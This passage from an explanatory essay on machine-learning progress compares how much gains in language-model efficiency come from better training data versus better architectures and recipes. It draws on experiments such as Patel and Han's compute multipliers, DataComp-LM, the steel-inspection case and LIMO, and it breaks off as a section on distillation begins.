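Each multiplier comes from a pair of curves that plot benchmark score against training compute. If a recipe scores 40 with 10¹⁹ FLOPs on the 2019 dataset, and its curve on the 2025 dataset first reaches 40 at 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, the multiplier is about 12.

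The multiplier is therefore the horizontal distance between curves, while comparing scores measures the vertical distance. Where the curves are shallow, a small error in the score causes a large error in the multiplier. If ten times the compute adds 10 points, an error of one point changes the multiplier by about 26%. Patel and Han trained each model on these curves at least three times, from different random starting points, to reduce the noise.

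The results are still somewhat noisy. GPT-NeoX, the 2022 recipe in Patel and Han's series, scored below GPT-2 at the largest budget, although it predicted educational web text better. Differences in tuning may also have affected the results. For OLMo-2, Patel and Han could use learning rates that Ai2 had already worked out for models of this size, but they had to estimate good values for the older recipes. If those estimates were slightly off, part of the 3.7 came from better tuning.

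### Why the two gains did not multiply

Patel and Han also concluded that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent, so that nobody needs the newest recipe to benefit from the newest data. They scored all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and fitted a simple formula:

score = average + recipe effect + data effect

This explained 88% of the variance in the scores. The other 12% includes random noise and any interaction between recipe and data, and they trained each combination in this grid only once.

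If the gains were independent in compute as well, the newest recipe on the newest data would have a multiplier of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. Patel and Han measured the joint gain directly and found 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 over six years. Their error range of 1.49 to 1.65 times a year compounds to between 11 and 20, so noise is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

The two results are compatible because effects that add up in points need not multiply in compute. If ten times the compute adds 10 points to a model's score, a multiplier of 12.0 is worth 10.8 points and a multiplier of 3.7 is worth 5.7. At equal compute, the newest recipe on the newest data then scores 16.5 points more than the 2019 pair. The joint multiplier is the factor by which the new pair's compute must be cut to lower its score by those 16.5 points. That factor is 44 if the new pair also gains 10 points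 from each tenfold increase in compute, but only 15 if it gains 14 points.

The additive formula was fitted at one budget, so it can't show how steep the curves are. It also describes 49 combinations only on average, so it could overestimate the one that pairs the newest recipe with the newest data.

Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall among changes to the recipe alone. They undid four improvements made to the transformer since 2017, both separately and together. Multiplying the separate effects gives a predicted 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but undoing all four together caused only a 1.33-fold loss. Removing one part from a system designed around it exaggerates what that part contributed. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than it did in a Model T.

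Because of the shortfall, data's share of the credit depends on which upgrade comes first. This assumes that both of Patel and Han's separate figures start from the 2019 pair. If the dataset improves first, it contributes a factor of 12.0 and the recipe then contributes only 1.25. If the recipe improves first, it contributes 3.7 and the dataset then contributes about 4.1. Data contributes more in either order, but its lead may be very large or very small. Comparing 12.0 with 3.7 is correct for two separate upgrades, but it doesn't show how to divide the credit for making both.

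### What happens if the comparison starts before the transformer

Starting in 2019 also favours data, because the transformer was already two years old and every recipe in the experiment uses it. Gundlach and colleagues started earlier, with LSTMs.

They trained models with up to 29 million parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web text, tuned the learning rate for each kind of network, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to come within 3.4 of the lowest possible loss, and 29 times as much to come within 2.5. They estimate a gap of about 77 times at the amounts of compute typical of 2017.

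The gap grows because the transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. The part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is compute. To match the transformer's loss, the LSTM's compute must grow in proportion to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage by about 10^0.39, or 2.4.

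Changes made after 2017 show no such pattern at these sizes. The transformer with four improvements undone had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, and was only slightly less efficient. This fits Patel and Han's finding that recipes gave a modest gain.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Estimated multiplier | Share of the total, in logarithms |
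|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

A mixture-of-experts network uses only some of its parameters for each token. The Chinchilla correction is hard to credit to either data or model design, since it changed neither the kind of network nor the quality of the text.

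These totals are fragile because they extend the curves to a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, tens of thousands of times larger than any run in the experiments. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper extended the curves further. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the work, summarised it as attributing 91% of the gains at 2 × 10²³ FLOPs to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Epoch AI's essay quotes that version's total of more than 20,000 at about 10²³ FLOPs.

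We can learn little about the effect of data from the transformer's large gain. The researchers trained every model on C4 and judged it by its loss on C4, so the experiments could not detect a gain from better data. Based on other people's work, they thought better data might give up to a threefold gain, but they considered this too uncertain to include.

Their total of 3,360 falls short of the 22,000 estimated by Ho and colleagues by a factor of 6.5. Some readers have cited the paper in support of Millidge, but Alex Fogelson, one of its coauthors, wrote that the researchers do not claim that data must fill the gap, and "certainly are not claiming" that data explains improvements in capabilities more broadly. Their multipliers measure loss, and nobody understands well how loss relates to performance on real tasks.

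The two experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest. Switching to the transformer was probably the largest single efficiency improvement since 2012. After 2019, every serious recipe already included it, and changing the data then helped more than changing the recipe, at least in small models.

The paper also shows how much an estimate can depend on the baseline. Suppose a developer adopts a mixture-of-experts transformer and then changes nothing except the budget, which grows every year. The developer's methods seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. They show no improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer, because they are twice as efficient every year.

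### Whether large models need clean data

Patel and Han warn that their result may not hold for larger models. A model with few parameters has limited capacity, so learning from spam and broken web pages leaves less room for anything useful. A very large model may have enough capacity for both.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this idea. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept half the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes on each version until further training stopped helping.

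The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions, however long it trained. For models with 330 million parameters or more, training on the unfiltered text eventually gave better results than training on any of the five filtered versions. Large models even benefited from documents with their words in random order, presumably because a shuffled sentence about France still places "France" near "Paris".

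The unfiltered text gave better results only after a great deal of training. Mohri and colleagues measured how the compute needed to reach that point grows with the amount of text and projected it to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, which covers Common Crawl up to 2023. At that size, unfiltered text would overtake one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOPs, roughly 2,000 times their estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest current pretraining runs. If the projection is right, filtering still helps today's largest models. The benefit is likely to be smaller than in Patel and Han's experiment, and the best filters are likely to be looser.

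The earlier *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found the same tendency in models that match images with text. Keeping only the best 10–20% of the data worked best with little compute, but it became the worst choice once training was 20 times as long, because the model had seen the same few examples too often.

Developers train large commercial models on far more text than the Chinchilla law recommends, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. This makes strict filtering even harder. According to Mohri and colleagues, one heavily filtered public dataset keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens, which is less than even the Chinchilla law recommends for a trillion-parameter model.

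There is also evidence that larger models benefit more from better data. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compared models that handle both images and text at three sizes, changing only the curation of the pretraining data. After adjusting for answer length, curated data raised accuracy by 17.55 percentage points on average, and the gain was greater for larger models. The curated models are named after Datology, which sells data curation and so has an interest in this result. The paper also studied a different kind of model from Mohri and colleagues, and it measured accuracy, while they mainly measured loss.

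These findings are compatible. Removing junk may matter less for a large model, while adding material that teaches a missing skill may matter more. Patel and Han's 12.0 combines both effects, because UltraFineWeb differs from OpenWebText in size, sources and filtering.

### How design makes larger training runs possible

Patel and Han give the strongest defence of architecture when they discuss their own result. They suggest that better designs mattered mainly because they made it possible to use large amounts of compute at all. They compare old recipes to a sailboat and new ones to a container ship, which may be no faster but can carry a load that would sink the sailboat.

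A compute multiplier cannot measure this kind of improvement. If the old method fails above a certain size, no amount of compute will let it match the new one, so the multiplier is undefined. At a small size where both methods work, the multiplier might be close to 1.

Training can break down if the network is unstable, because the corrections to its parameters may suddenly become enormous and destroy what the model has learned. Patel and Han saw such spikes in their GPT-3 recipe even at their small scale. Training can also break down if a design runs out of memory or leaves most of the processors waiting for one another.

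Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives the example of long documents. The original transformer could in principle read a text of any length, but it had to store so much information about earlier words that its processors soon spent almost all their time waiting for memory. A 2019 design reduced the storage but made the model worse. Later designs recovered most of the lost quality while still using little memory. Byrnes thinks these changes were probably very important, but he couldn't find a way to quantify them.

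Much engineering only keeps efficiency from falling as clusters grow. In 2019 Nvidia's Megatron-LM project reached 30% of a single processor's peak speed. In 2025 Meta reached 39% for Llama 4 while coordinating 32,000 processors. A calculation of training efficiency would show almost no progress, although the 2019 software could not have managed the larger cluster.

Some designs also save more compute at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites two studies that found larger gains, one of 7 times at 10²² FLOPs and one of 20 times at 10²⁰. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it grew with compute. If that pattern is right, experiments at 10¹⁹ FLOPs will undervalue mixture-of-experts.

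Nobody has published a crossed experiment at the largest scale, so this evidence doesn't show that architecture matters more than data there. It does mean that the 3.7 figure is a poor guide to what a developer would lose by returning to the 2019 recipe. A model the size of Patel and Han's would need a few times the compute, while the training run for one of the largest current models might fail.

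### An ability that short tests do not measure

Patel and Han's benchmarks consist mainly of short questions. In *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues found large effects of architecture that such questions do not reveal.

Working mainly at Ai2, they trained 26 models, called OlmPool. Each had seven to eight billion parameters and learned from the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, with the same learning rates. They then trained every model on another 10 billion tokens of long documents. Training one such model takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, roughly 600 times Patel and Han's largest compute budget.

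The models differed in four choices that the makers of well-known models had already adopted for good reasons:

- *QK norm* rescales the quantities that attention compares, which keeps training stable.
- *Grouped-query attention* makes several parts of the attention mechanism share stored information, which saves memory.
- *Sliding windows* restrict most layers to the nearest 4,096 tokens, which saves memory and computation.
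- *Shorter passages* in pretraining, of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192, make pretraining cheaper. This is a training setting and not part of the architecture.

The researchers tested the finished models on tasks involving about 32,000 tokens of text, such as finding a fact or answering a question about a document. Scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, so the worst model scored 47% below the best.

Most of the choices did little harm alone. Sliding windows lowered the score by about one point in a model without grouped-query attention, but by nine points on average in a model with it. The number of the four choices a model contained predicted its score better than anything else the researchers tried, and explained 67% of the variance.

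Before the training on long documents, the models looked almost the same. Their average results on 16 ordinary benchmarks explained only 17% of the variance in the later scores, so a laboratory that chose its architecture using those benchmarks would not have foreseen the later differences.

More data did not remove the difference. After training on 50 billion tokens of long documents, the worst architecture still scored lower than the Llama 3 architecture did after one billion. In a comparison of two architectures, the gap also persisted after two trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. The researchers did not try different kinds of long documents, so a better dataset might still narrow the gap.

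This is the clearest counterexample to Betker's claim that the dataset alone determines what a model becomes. It also affects how to interpret Patel and Han's 3.7 multiplier, because OLMo-2, the newest recipe in their experiment, includes QK norm. The multiplier may reflect any benefit QK norm has for stability or short questions, but it cannot reflect the harm on long documents, because no model in the experiment read more than 2,048 tokens at once.

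### Data chosen to resemble the test

Training data that closely matches a benchmark can also exaggerate what better data achieves. Millidge says this of the progress he attributes to data. He compares Qwen3 to a child drilled for an exam since birth, and Llama 2 to a child with no preparation. Llama 2 can probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't cover those. He uses "high quality" largely to mean data that matches the tasks people care about or, "cynically", the evaluations.

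Patel and Han's results give some evidence of this. The Pile, a dataset from 2020 that combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, patents and court opinions, scored well below OpenWebText, which is older, smaller and less varied. The OLMES questions are in everyday English, so patents probably don't help much. The Pile might well have scored higher than OpenWebText on a test of programming or law. Patel and Han say that other benchmarks would give very different numbers.

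Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, explain when matching the data to the test should matter. They distinguish curation that raises the best performance a model can ever reach from curation that only gets it there sooner. In their mathematical analysis, curation gives a lasting gain only if the ordinary training data doesn't match the target task. Otherwise, a model trained for long enough on the ordinary data will do as well as any curation could make it.

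They checked this by training language models on seven kinds of text and weighting all seven equally in the evaluation, so an even training mixture matched the target by design. Five published methods for finding a better mixture gave average perplexities (a measure of prediction error) between 19.66 and 20.17. The even mixture scored 19.71, so no method beat it by more than the noise.

On this account, part of the 12.0 probably reflects a better match between newer datasets and the sort of question in OLMES. That is a real gain for someone who wants a model to answer everyday questions, but it makes the 12.0 an overestimate of progress in general ability. In a 2025 study by Saada and colleagues, which Mohri and colleagues cite, filtering with a quality classifier could similarly raise benchmark scores without improving the prediction of high-quality text.

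The same objection affects recipes much less, because a different optimiser or normalisation method contains no information about the benchmark. A fairer comparison would use benchmarks written after the datasets, on subjects the dataset builders did not have in mind.

### Two attempts to explain the whole record

Byrnes tries to sort all the progress since 2018 into five groups. He puts improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself, at less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. The other groups are designs for long texts, engineering for particular hardware, better data, and changes such as reinforcement learning. He says he has no experience training language models, and he revised the essay heavily after criticism.

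As a check, he uses nanochat, a small open training project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, while OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down:

| Source of the saving | Suggested factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Engineering for particular hardware | 2.5 |
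| Better data | 8 |

He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible. Patel and Han's experiment, seven months later, covered nearly the same period and also began with GPT-2. Their figures of 3.7 for recipes and 12.0 for data are close enough to his 5 and 8 to give his account some support.

In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives weight to both data and model design. Ho guesses that software now improves about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50, once later stages of training are included. Over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3, that rate would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency, which is hard to believe because the two models have such similar designs. Part of the gain could come from better data, or from a few inventions, such as the transformer, whose benefits grew with training budgets. Ho is not convinced that either effect, as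 measured so far, is large enough.

One of Ho's observations suggests that the most recent progress came from data. In the year before Ho's essay appeared in February 2026, models improved a great deal although the compute used to train them grew little. Better data can explain this more easily than inventions that help only at larger scales. Reinforcement learning could also explain it. Patel and Han believe that much of the progress of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, but neither their experiment nor Gundlach and colleagues' includes it.

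## Task-specific data against a better model

Few practitioners train a large model from scratch. They have a task, a choice of models to download and a few weeks, and they must decide whether to spend the time on data or on a better model. The usual argument for data has four premises:

1. The available models are so similar that switching between them, or redesigning one, gains little.
2. Those models saw few examples of the task in training.
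3. The practitioner can get good examples of it.
4. An hour spent on the examples improves the results more than an hour spent on the model.

Andrew Ng has argued for all four. In Scale AI's *From Big Data to Good Data with Andrew Ng* (2021), a talk transcript, he calls the code "almost a solved problem" for many short-term commercial applications, because anyone can download a good open-source network. *Deep learning pioneer Andrew Ng says companies should get 'data-centric'* (Kahn, 2022) reports his business argument that if every company can use the same code, only its data can set a company apart. Ng's company, Landing AI, sells software for this kind of work.

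Although many architectures are alike, many base models differ. Qwen and Llama have nearly the same design, but after identical training on the Countdown puzzle, one scored about twice as high as the other. Practitioners can find a gain like this in an afternoon by comparing base models.

Some tasks are rarer in training data than others. A general language model has probably read many complaints about late parcels. Examples for factory inspection are harder to find because, as Ng says in the same talk, no plant has made a million scratched smartphones to photograph. Even a common task can involve unfamiliar data in a new place. Ng describes networks that read X-rays as well as radiologists at Stanford's hospital but do much worse at an older hospital with older machines.

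Examples of defects are often hard to get because factories try to prevent defects and can't easily produce more of them for a dataset. Ng told a 2022 conference that most of the manufacturers he had spoken to had 50 or fewer images of each defect (Wodecki, 2022, *Google Brain’s Andrew Ng says data-centric approach boosts AI success*).

Ng's version of the last premise is milder than the slogan. He says that once a team has chosen reasonable training settings, working on the data often brings at least as much progress as spending the same time trying newer algorithms. He is advising commercial projects, not research.

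### Good for one task and bad for another

"Good data" has no meaning until someone names the task. Let P(D) be the score on the target task of a fixed model recipe trained on dataset D, and let D₀ be the dataset in use now. Then:

value of D = P(D) − P(D₀)

If the target task changes, P changes with it, and the same dataset can go from helpful to harmful.

Wang and colleagues tested several mixing methods and found none that beat an even mixture on average. They also published the scores for each kind of text. The table compares perplexities for the even mixture and for one chosen by DoGE, a method that sets the proportions automatically. Lower perplexity is better.

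| Kind of text | Even mixture | DoGE mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 39.6 | 35.5 |
| Web pages (C4) | 49.7 | 42.4 |
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 23.9 |
| Computer code | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| Average of all seven kinds | 19.7 | 20.2 |

The two averages are almost equal, but the DoGE mixture is about 10% better for books and 30% worse for code. It would suit a company building a tool for novelists but not one building a tool for programmers.

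Languages differ in the same way. For *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026), DatologyAI, the data-curation company behind the study of answer length described earlier, trained models of three billion parameters on half English text and half text in one of 13 other languages. Curating only the English half raised scores in the other languages by 3.9% on average, though Bengali did not benefit. Curating the other half too, with filters built for each language, raised the average gain to 16.9%. The baseline for both gains was a random sample of public datasets that other teams had already filtered heavily for general use.

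### Selecting training text from the web

A filter built for general use still has a target, although its builders may not state one. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) shows this most clearly. It describes a competition in which entrants could change only the data. The organisers supplied 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a fixed transformer recipe at several sizes, and 53 tests. Their main score covers 22 of those tests, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. They also built their own dataset and measured the effect of each step in building it.

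An extraction program pulls the readable text out of each page and leaves out menus and other clutter. Models trained on text from two careful extractors scored 24.1 and 24.5, compared with 20.7 for the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies, which many earlier datasets used.

**Rules.** Simple tests remove spam, very short pages and pages that keep repeating themselves.

**Deduplication.** The web contains many copies of the same text, which models tend to memorise. One method of removing them, MinHash, reduces each document to a short numerical fingerprint. Documents with similar fingerprints probably share most of their wording. Another method, the Bloom filter, keeps a compact record of the word sequences already processed, and passages made up mostly of sequences in that record are dropped. The two methods led to scores within 0.2 points of each other, but the Bloom filter was easier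 to run on very large collections.

The researchers gathered about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half ordinary web pages. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses words and pairs of neighbouring words, to tell the two groups apart. They then used it to score every remaining page and kept the top 10%.

The choice of good examples mattered a great deal. The trained network scored 35.7 when the examples were Wikipedia articles, and 41.0 when they were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The tests consist mostly of questions, so text that resembles clear answers was a better guide. Human ratings of quality were of limited use for finding good training text.

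Developers often add sources with a good reputation, such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, but whether these improve a dataset depends on the text they replace. Making them a third of the training text raised the score of C4 from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered the score of the researchers' own filtered text from 31.1 to 29.5.

A seven-billion-parameter model trained on the final dataset plus some code and mathematics scored 63.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66.2% with 6.6 times the compute. The classifier might have raised the score by selecting pages that contained the exam questions, so the researchers removed every overlap they could detect and repeated a smaller training run. The score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%.

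The filtered text was weaker for programming and mathematics, which Li and colleagues attribute to their focus on general language tests, so they added code and mathematics to the final training run. Their experiments show that careful data selection can matter a great deal when the training recipe is fixed. The experiments can't show whether entrants would have gained more by putting the same effort into the model, because the rules did not allow that.

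### The steel plant

Ng's best-known case compares work on the model with work on the data. A steel manufacturer wanted software to find 39 types of defect in photographs of steel sheets. According to Wodecki, the existing system was 76.2% accurate, and two months of work on the model brought no improvement. Ng's engineers then worked on the data for two weeks and reached 93.1%.

Ng has described one of the problems they found. About 30 of roughly 10,000 images showed specks of lubricant on the steel. Two people had drawn boxes around the specks in different but reasonable ways, and the teams working on the model had not noticed the difference.

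Those 30 images cannot explain the result. They make up 0.3% of the dataset, so if the test images had similar proportions, correcting them could raise overall accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The engineers must have fixed much more, but Ng does not list what.

Landing AI's *LandingLens Deep-Learning Software Cracks Complex Steel Inspection Code* (2021) is a sales brochure for the tool the engineers used. It reports an old accuracy of 70% to 80%, below that of the plant's human inspectors, and that the team spent less than a tenth of its time on the model. It does not give the number of test images or whether common defects counted for more than rare ones.

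The whole gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with only 100 test images, 16.9 points would be more than three times the standard error. But this dataset can show very little about any single defect. If the engineers kept 10 of the 30 lubricant images for testing, each image would be worth 10 points, and a system whose true accuracy was 80% could easily score 60% or 100%.

A bigger worry is that the engineers may also have relabelled the test images. Ng's letter *Data-Centric AI Development* gives an example in which transcribers write the same hesitation as "um" 70% of the time and "erm" 30% of the time. A speech recogniser that always writes "um" will score 70%. If someone changes all the test labels to "um", the same recogniser will score 100%. Some of the 16.9 points could have come from this kind of relabelling.

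Inconsistent labels harm training most when the dataset is small. In the Scale AI talk, Ng points out that errors average out in very large datasets. A plant with 30 images of a defect can't rely on that, so it makes sense to check the labels first.

The retailer could run a fairer comparison. Two clerks would separately label the same 500 test complaints and settle their disagreements before the engineers start. One engineer would then spend two weeks on the training labels and another two weeks on the model, and both would be tested on those 500 complaints. Raschka, in *What is data-centric AI*, warns against changing the data and the model together in such experiments, because nobody could then tell which change helped. For ordinary projects he recommends alternating between the two, starting with the data, because better data will benefit every model the team tries later.

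### Changing only the data in vision-language models

DatologyAI's *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) is a much better documented test of the curation the company sells. It compares models that answer questions about images. At each of three sizes, DatologyAI trained one model on about 10 million examples from a public collection called MAmmoTH-VL and another on a curated version of it, using the same architecture, recipe and number of training tokens. The company curated the data by removing duplicates, filtering, changing the mixture and adding synthetic examples, some written for particular tasks.

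| Parameters | Accuracy with original data | Accuracy with curated data | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 48.9% | 61.9% | 13.0 |
| 2 billion | 53.8% | 65.5% | 11.7 |
| 4 billion | 54.7% | 68.7% | 14.0 |

Averaged over 20 public benchmarks, making the model four times as large raised accuracy by 5.8 points with the original data, while curating the data for the smallest model raised it by 13.0. This directly supports working on data before paying for a larger model of the same kind. The models were trained on equal numbers of tokens, but the comparison leaves out the labour and compute that went into the curation.

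Much of the gain came from grounding, the ability to find the object that a phrase describes and mark its position in the image. On the company's own set of tests, curation raised the two-billion-parameter model's grounding score by 57.1 points and its score for general questions by 1.6. The average gain was 11.3 points with grounding included and 5.6 without it. MAmmoTH-VL was evidently poor training data for grounding, so part of the gain came from correcting a large weakness in the original dataset.

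DatologyAI also separated the benchmarks whose formats had influenced its curation from those it had not used. The gain was 15.4 points on the first group and 7.2 on the second. Most of the difference came from four grounding tests, without which the gain on the first group was 4.8 points. All nine of the unused benchmarks improved, including one that requires comparing several images, which none of the training examples did. This suggests that the model learned more from the curated data than the format of particular tests.

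The case for data weakens when the practitioner can download a stronger model. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-2B scored 67.3% on the same 20 benchmarks, 13.5 points higher than the two-billion-parameter model trained on the original data. Curation gained 11.7 points for a model of that size. Alibaba used about 87 times as much compute, but a company that downloads Qwen3-VL-2B does not pay for that.

The curated models need less compute to run. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, the four-billion-parameter version answered in about 30 tokens on average, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B used 1,284. The curated model was 69.1% accurate and the Qwen model 70.4%, but the Qwen model needed 35 times as much compute for each correct answer. Some of the extra reasoning was useful, since at two billion parameters a reasoning model from the same family beat the curated model in four of eight groups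 of abilities. At four billion, it did so in only one.

Outsiders would find these results hard to repeat because DatologyAI describes its filters and synthetic data only in outline. The company also chose which dataset to improve, and a dataset that was already good for training models in grounding would have left less room for improvement.

### Lasting gains and faster training

Each DatologyAI experiment stopped at a fixed number of tokens, so a model trained on curated data might be ahead only because it learned faster. Wang and colleagues call this *acceleration*, and they use *advancement* to mean a lasting improvement in the best score a model can reach.

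The proof that a matched dataset cannot be improved on is short. Training is meant to find the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training data. If the target has the same distribution, those parameters also have the lowest average loss on the target.

In their experiment with a matched target, a mixing method called RegMix led the even mixture by 3.5 points of perplexity partway through training, but the lead had disappeared by the end. They then removed Common Crawl from the training text and made it the target. The even mixture of the other six sources finished at a perplexity of 49.2, while all five mixing methods finished between 40.2 and 41.1. This lead showed no sign of shrinking. The remaining sources included C4, which also consists of web pages, so the methods could give more weight to a suitable source.

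The paper's clearest comparison kept the model and the pool of data fixed and changed only the target. The model was TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and the pool was five billion tokens of mathematical web pages. A selection method called BLADE used a sample of the target to choose the 60% of tokens that seemed most useful for it.

When the sample came from the same web pages, the trained model averaged 17.5% on eight tests, compared with 17.2% for a model trained on the whole pool. When the sample came from collections of mathematics questions with worked solutions, the average was 31.3%. Most of the tests consisted of similar questions. The useful pages were already in the pool, but BLADE could find them only when the researchers used the right sample as its target.

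A practitioner would like to know in advance which situation applies. The researchers propose a measure called Δ, which requires one ordinary training run. In the simplest case, with one training set and one target, it is:

Δ = |(L_target − L_train) − (R_target − R_train)|

L is the loss of the model with ordinary training. R is the loss on the same documents of a reference model that has not learned from that training data. R serves as a baseline because some text is harder for any model to predict.

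Suppose the retailer trains a small language model on public product reviews and wants it to handle complaints. Its loss is 2.0 on the reviews and 2.6 on the complaints, a difference of 0.6. The reference model's loss is 2.4 on the reviews and 2.6 on the complaints, so complaints are about 0.2 harder in any case, and Δ is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If the retailer had trained on last year's complaints instead, the small model's loss might be 2.00 on those and 2.03 on the new ones, with no difference for the reference model. Δ would then be 0.03, and choosing among the old complaints would probably do little except shorten the training.

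In the mathematics experiment, Δ was 0.016 for the matched target, where BLADE gained 0.3 points, and 0.158 for the mismatched target, where it gained 14.1. The gain rose steadily as the researchers mixed in more of the mismatched target. No single threshold for Δ works in every case, so they compare it with how much it normally varies when the data and target match. A large value shows a mismatch, but the practitioner may not have data to correct it. Δ can also miss some mismatches, so a value near zero suggests a match without proving one.

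The proof assumes unlimited data, which practitioners never have. When the researchers cut the training pool to 300 million tokens, the model trained repeatedly on the smaller sources and began to memorise them. Δ rose to 0.649, although the kinds of text had not changed, and the best mixing method lowered perplexity from 28.6 to 26.0. A model trained on the retailer's 5,000 complaints could also begin to memorise them after a few passes.

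Inconsistent labels also create a mismatch. If half the training labels follow one clerk's rule and the company wants the other's, more complaints labelled the same way will not help. The steel plant may have gained so much from data work because its labels did not match what it wanted the system to learn.

### A thousand examples and the model that receives them

Two projects from early 2025 seem to make the strongest case for a small, carefully chosen dataset. In LIMO, short for "less is more for reasoning", Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems with detailed solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition with 30 questions, rose from about 17% to 57%. In s1, Muennighoff and colleagues used 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google model to raise the same base model's score from 27% to 50%. Making the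 model reason for longer raised the score to 57%.

The choice of examples mattered. The s1 paper selected a thousand problems from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on a random thousand from the same pool gave a score of 37%, four questions fewer than training on the selected thousand. Training on all 59,000 gave 53%, one question more than the selected thousand, but took over 50 times the computing time. A one-question difference isn't meaningful on a test this short, which suggests that the other 58,000 problems added little.

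LIMO also fine-tuned an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same examples. It has about as many parameters as the newer one and much the same architecture, but Alibaba had trained it on less text, including less mathematics. After fine-tuning, the older model scored about 10%.

Training on the 817 examples raised the newer model's score by 40 points. Using the newer model instead of the older one, with the same examples, raised the score by 47. The examples seem to have taught the newer model to use mathematics it had already learned, and the older model had learned less. This result is the best reason to doubt the practitioner's first premise. It still supports the view that data is the binding constraint for the field as a whole, because Alibaba's pretraining text probably accounts for most of the difference between the models, but it supports choosing the model first for someone with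 a thousand examples and a free choice of base models.

### Fine-tuning a small model or prompting a large one

Often, practitioners can only rent the best available model. They then have to choose between fine-tuning a small model on examples of the task and writing good instructions for a frontier model, one of the strongest on the market.

Small models do best when the task is narrow and the output has a strict form. *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025), from the business software company ServiceNow, tested models on turning a written request into an automated workflow. The output had to follow the company's own format, which would rarely appear in a general model's training data. Fine-tuning a small model gave results about 10% better on average than prompting much larger ones, including GPT-4o.

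Broad tasks favour the large model. In 2024 Predibase, a company that sold fine-tuning, compared 310 fine-tuned small models with GPT-4 on 31 tasks. On 25 tasks, the best small model beat GPT-4. GPT-4 did better on the other six, which included writing Python programs and answering questions from the MMLU exam. A few thousand examples can teach a model a format or a set of categories, but they can't supply knowledge of the 57 academic subjects MMLU covers. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current frontier model would probably win more of the 31 tasks.

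The retailer's complaints fall somewhere between these cases. Sorting them into four categories is a narrow task, but the only thing a frontier model might lack is the company's rule for smashed vases, which the retailer can put in the prompt. If both approaches reach the same accuracy, the choice depends on volume. Suppose the frontier model costs $0.002 per complaint and a fine-tuned small model costs $0.0002, but collecting the labels and tuning the model costs $4,000. The small model pays for itself after about 2.2 million complaints. A retailer with fewer complaints than that should write the prompt and spend its remaining time on the 500 test complaints, which it will need again whenever a new model comes out.

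## Distillation as a way of making training data

A Google model generated the reasoning in the s1 dataset, so fine-tuning on that dataset was a form of *distillation*, in which one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. A practitioner with too few examples of a task can often use a teacher to generate more. Distillation covers several procedures, which differ in where the text comes from and how much access to the teacher they need.

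### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A classifier gives each category a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small networks to reproduce the probabilities of large ones. If z_i is the logit of category i, its probability is:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the *temperature*, normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose the retailer's teacher model reads "the vase arrived smashed" and, leaving out the category "other", gives these logits:

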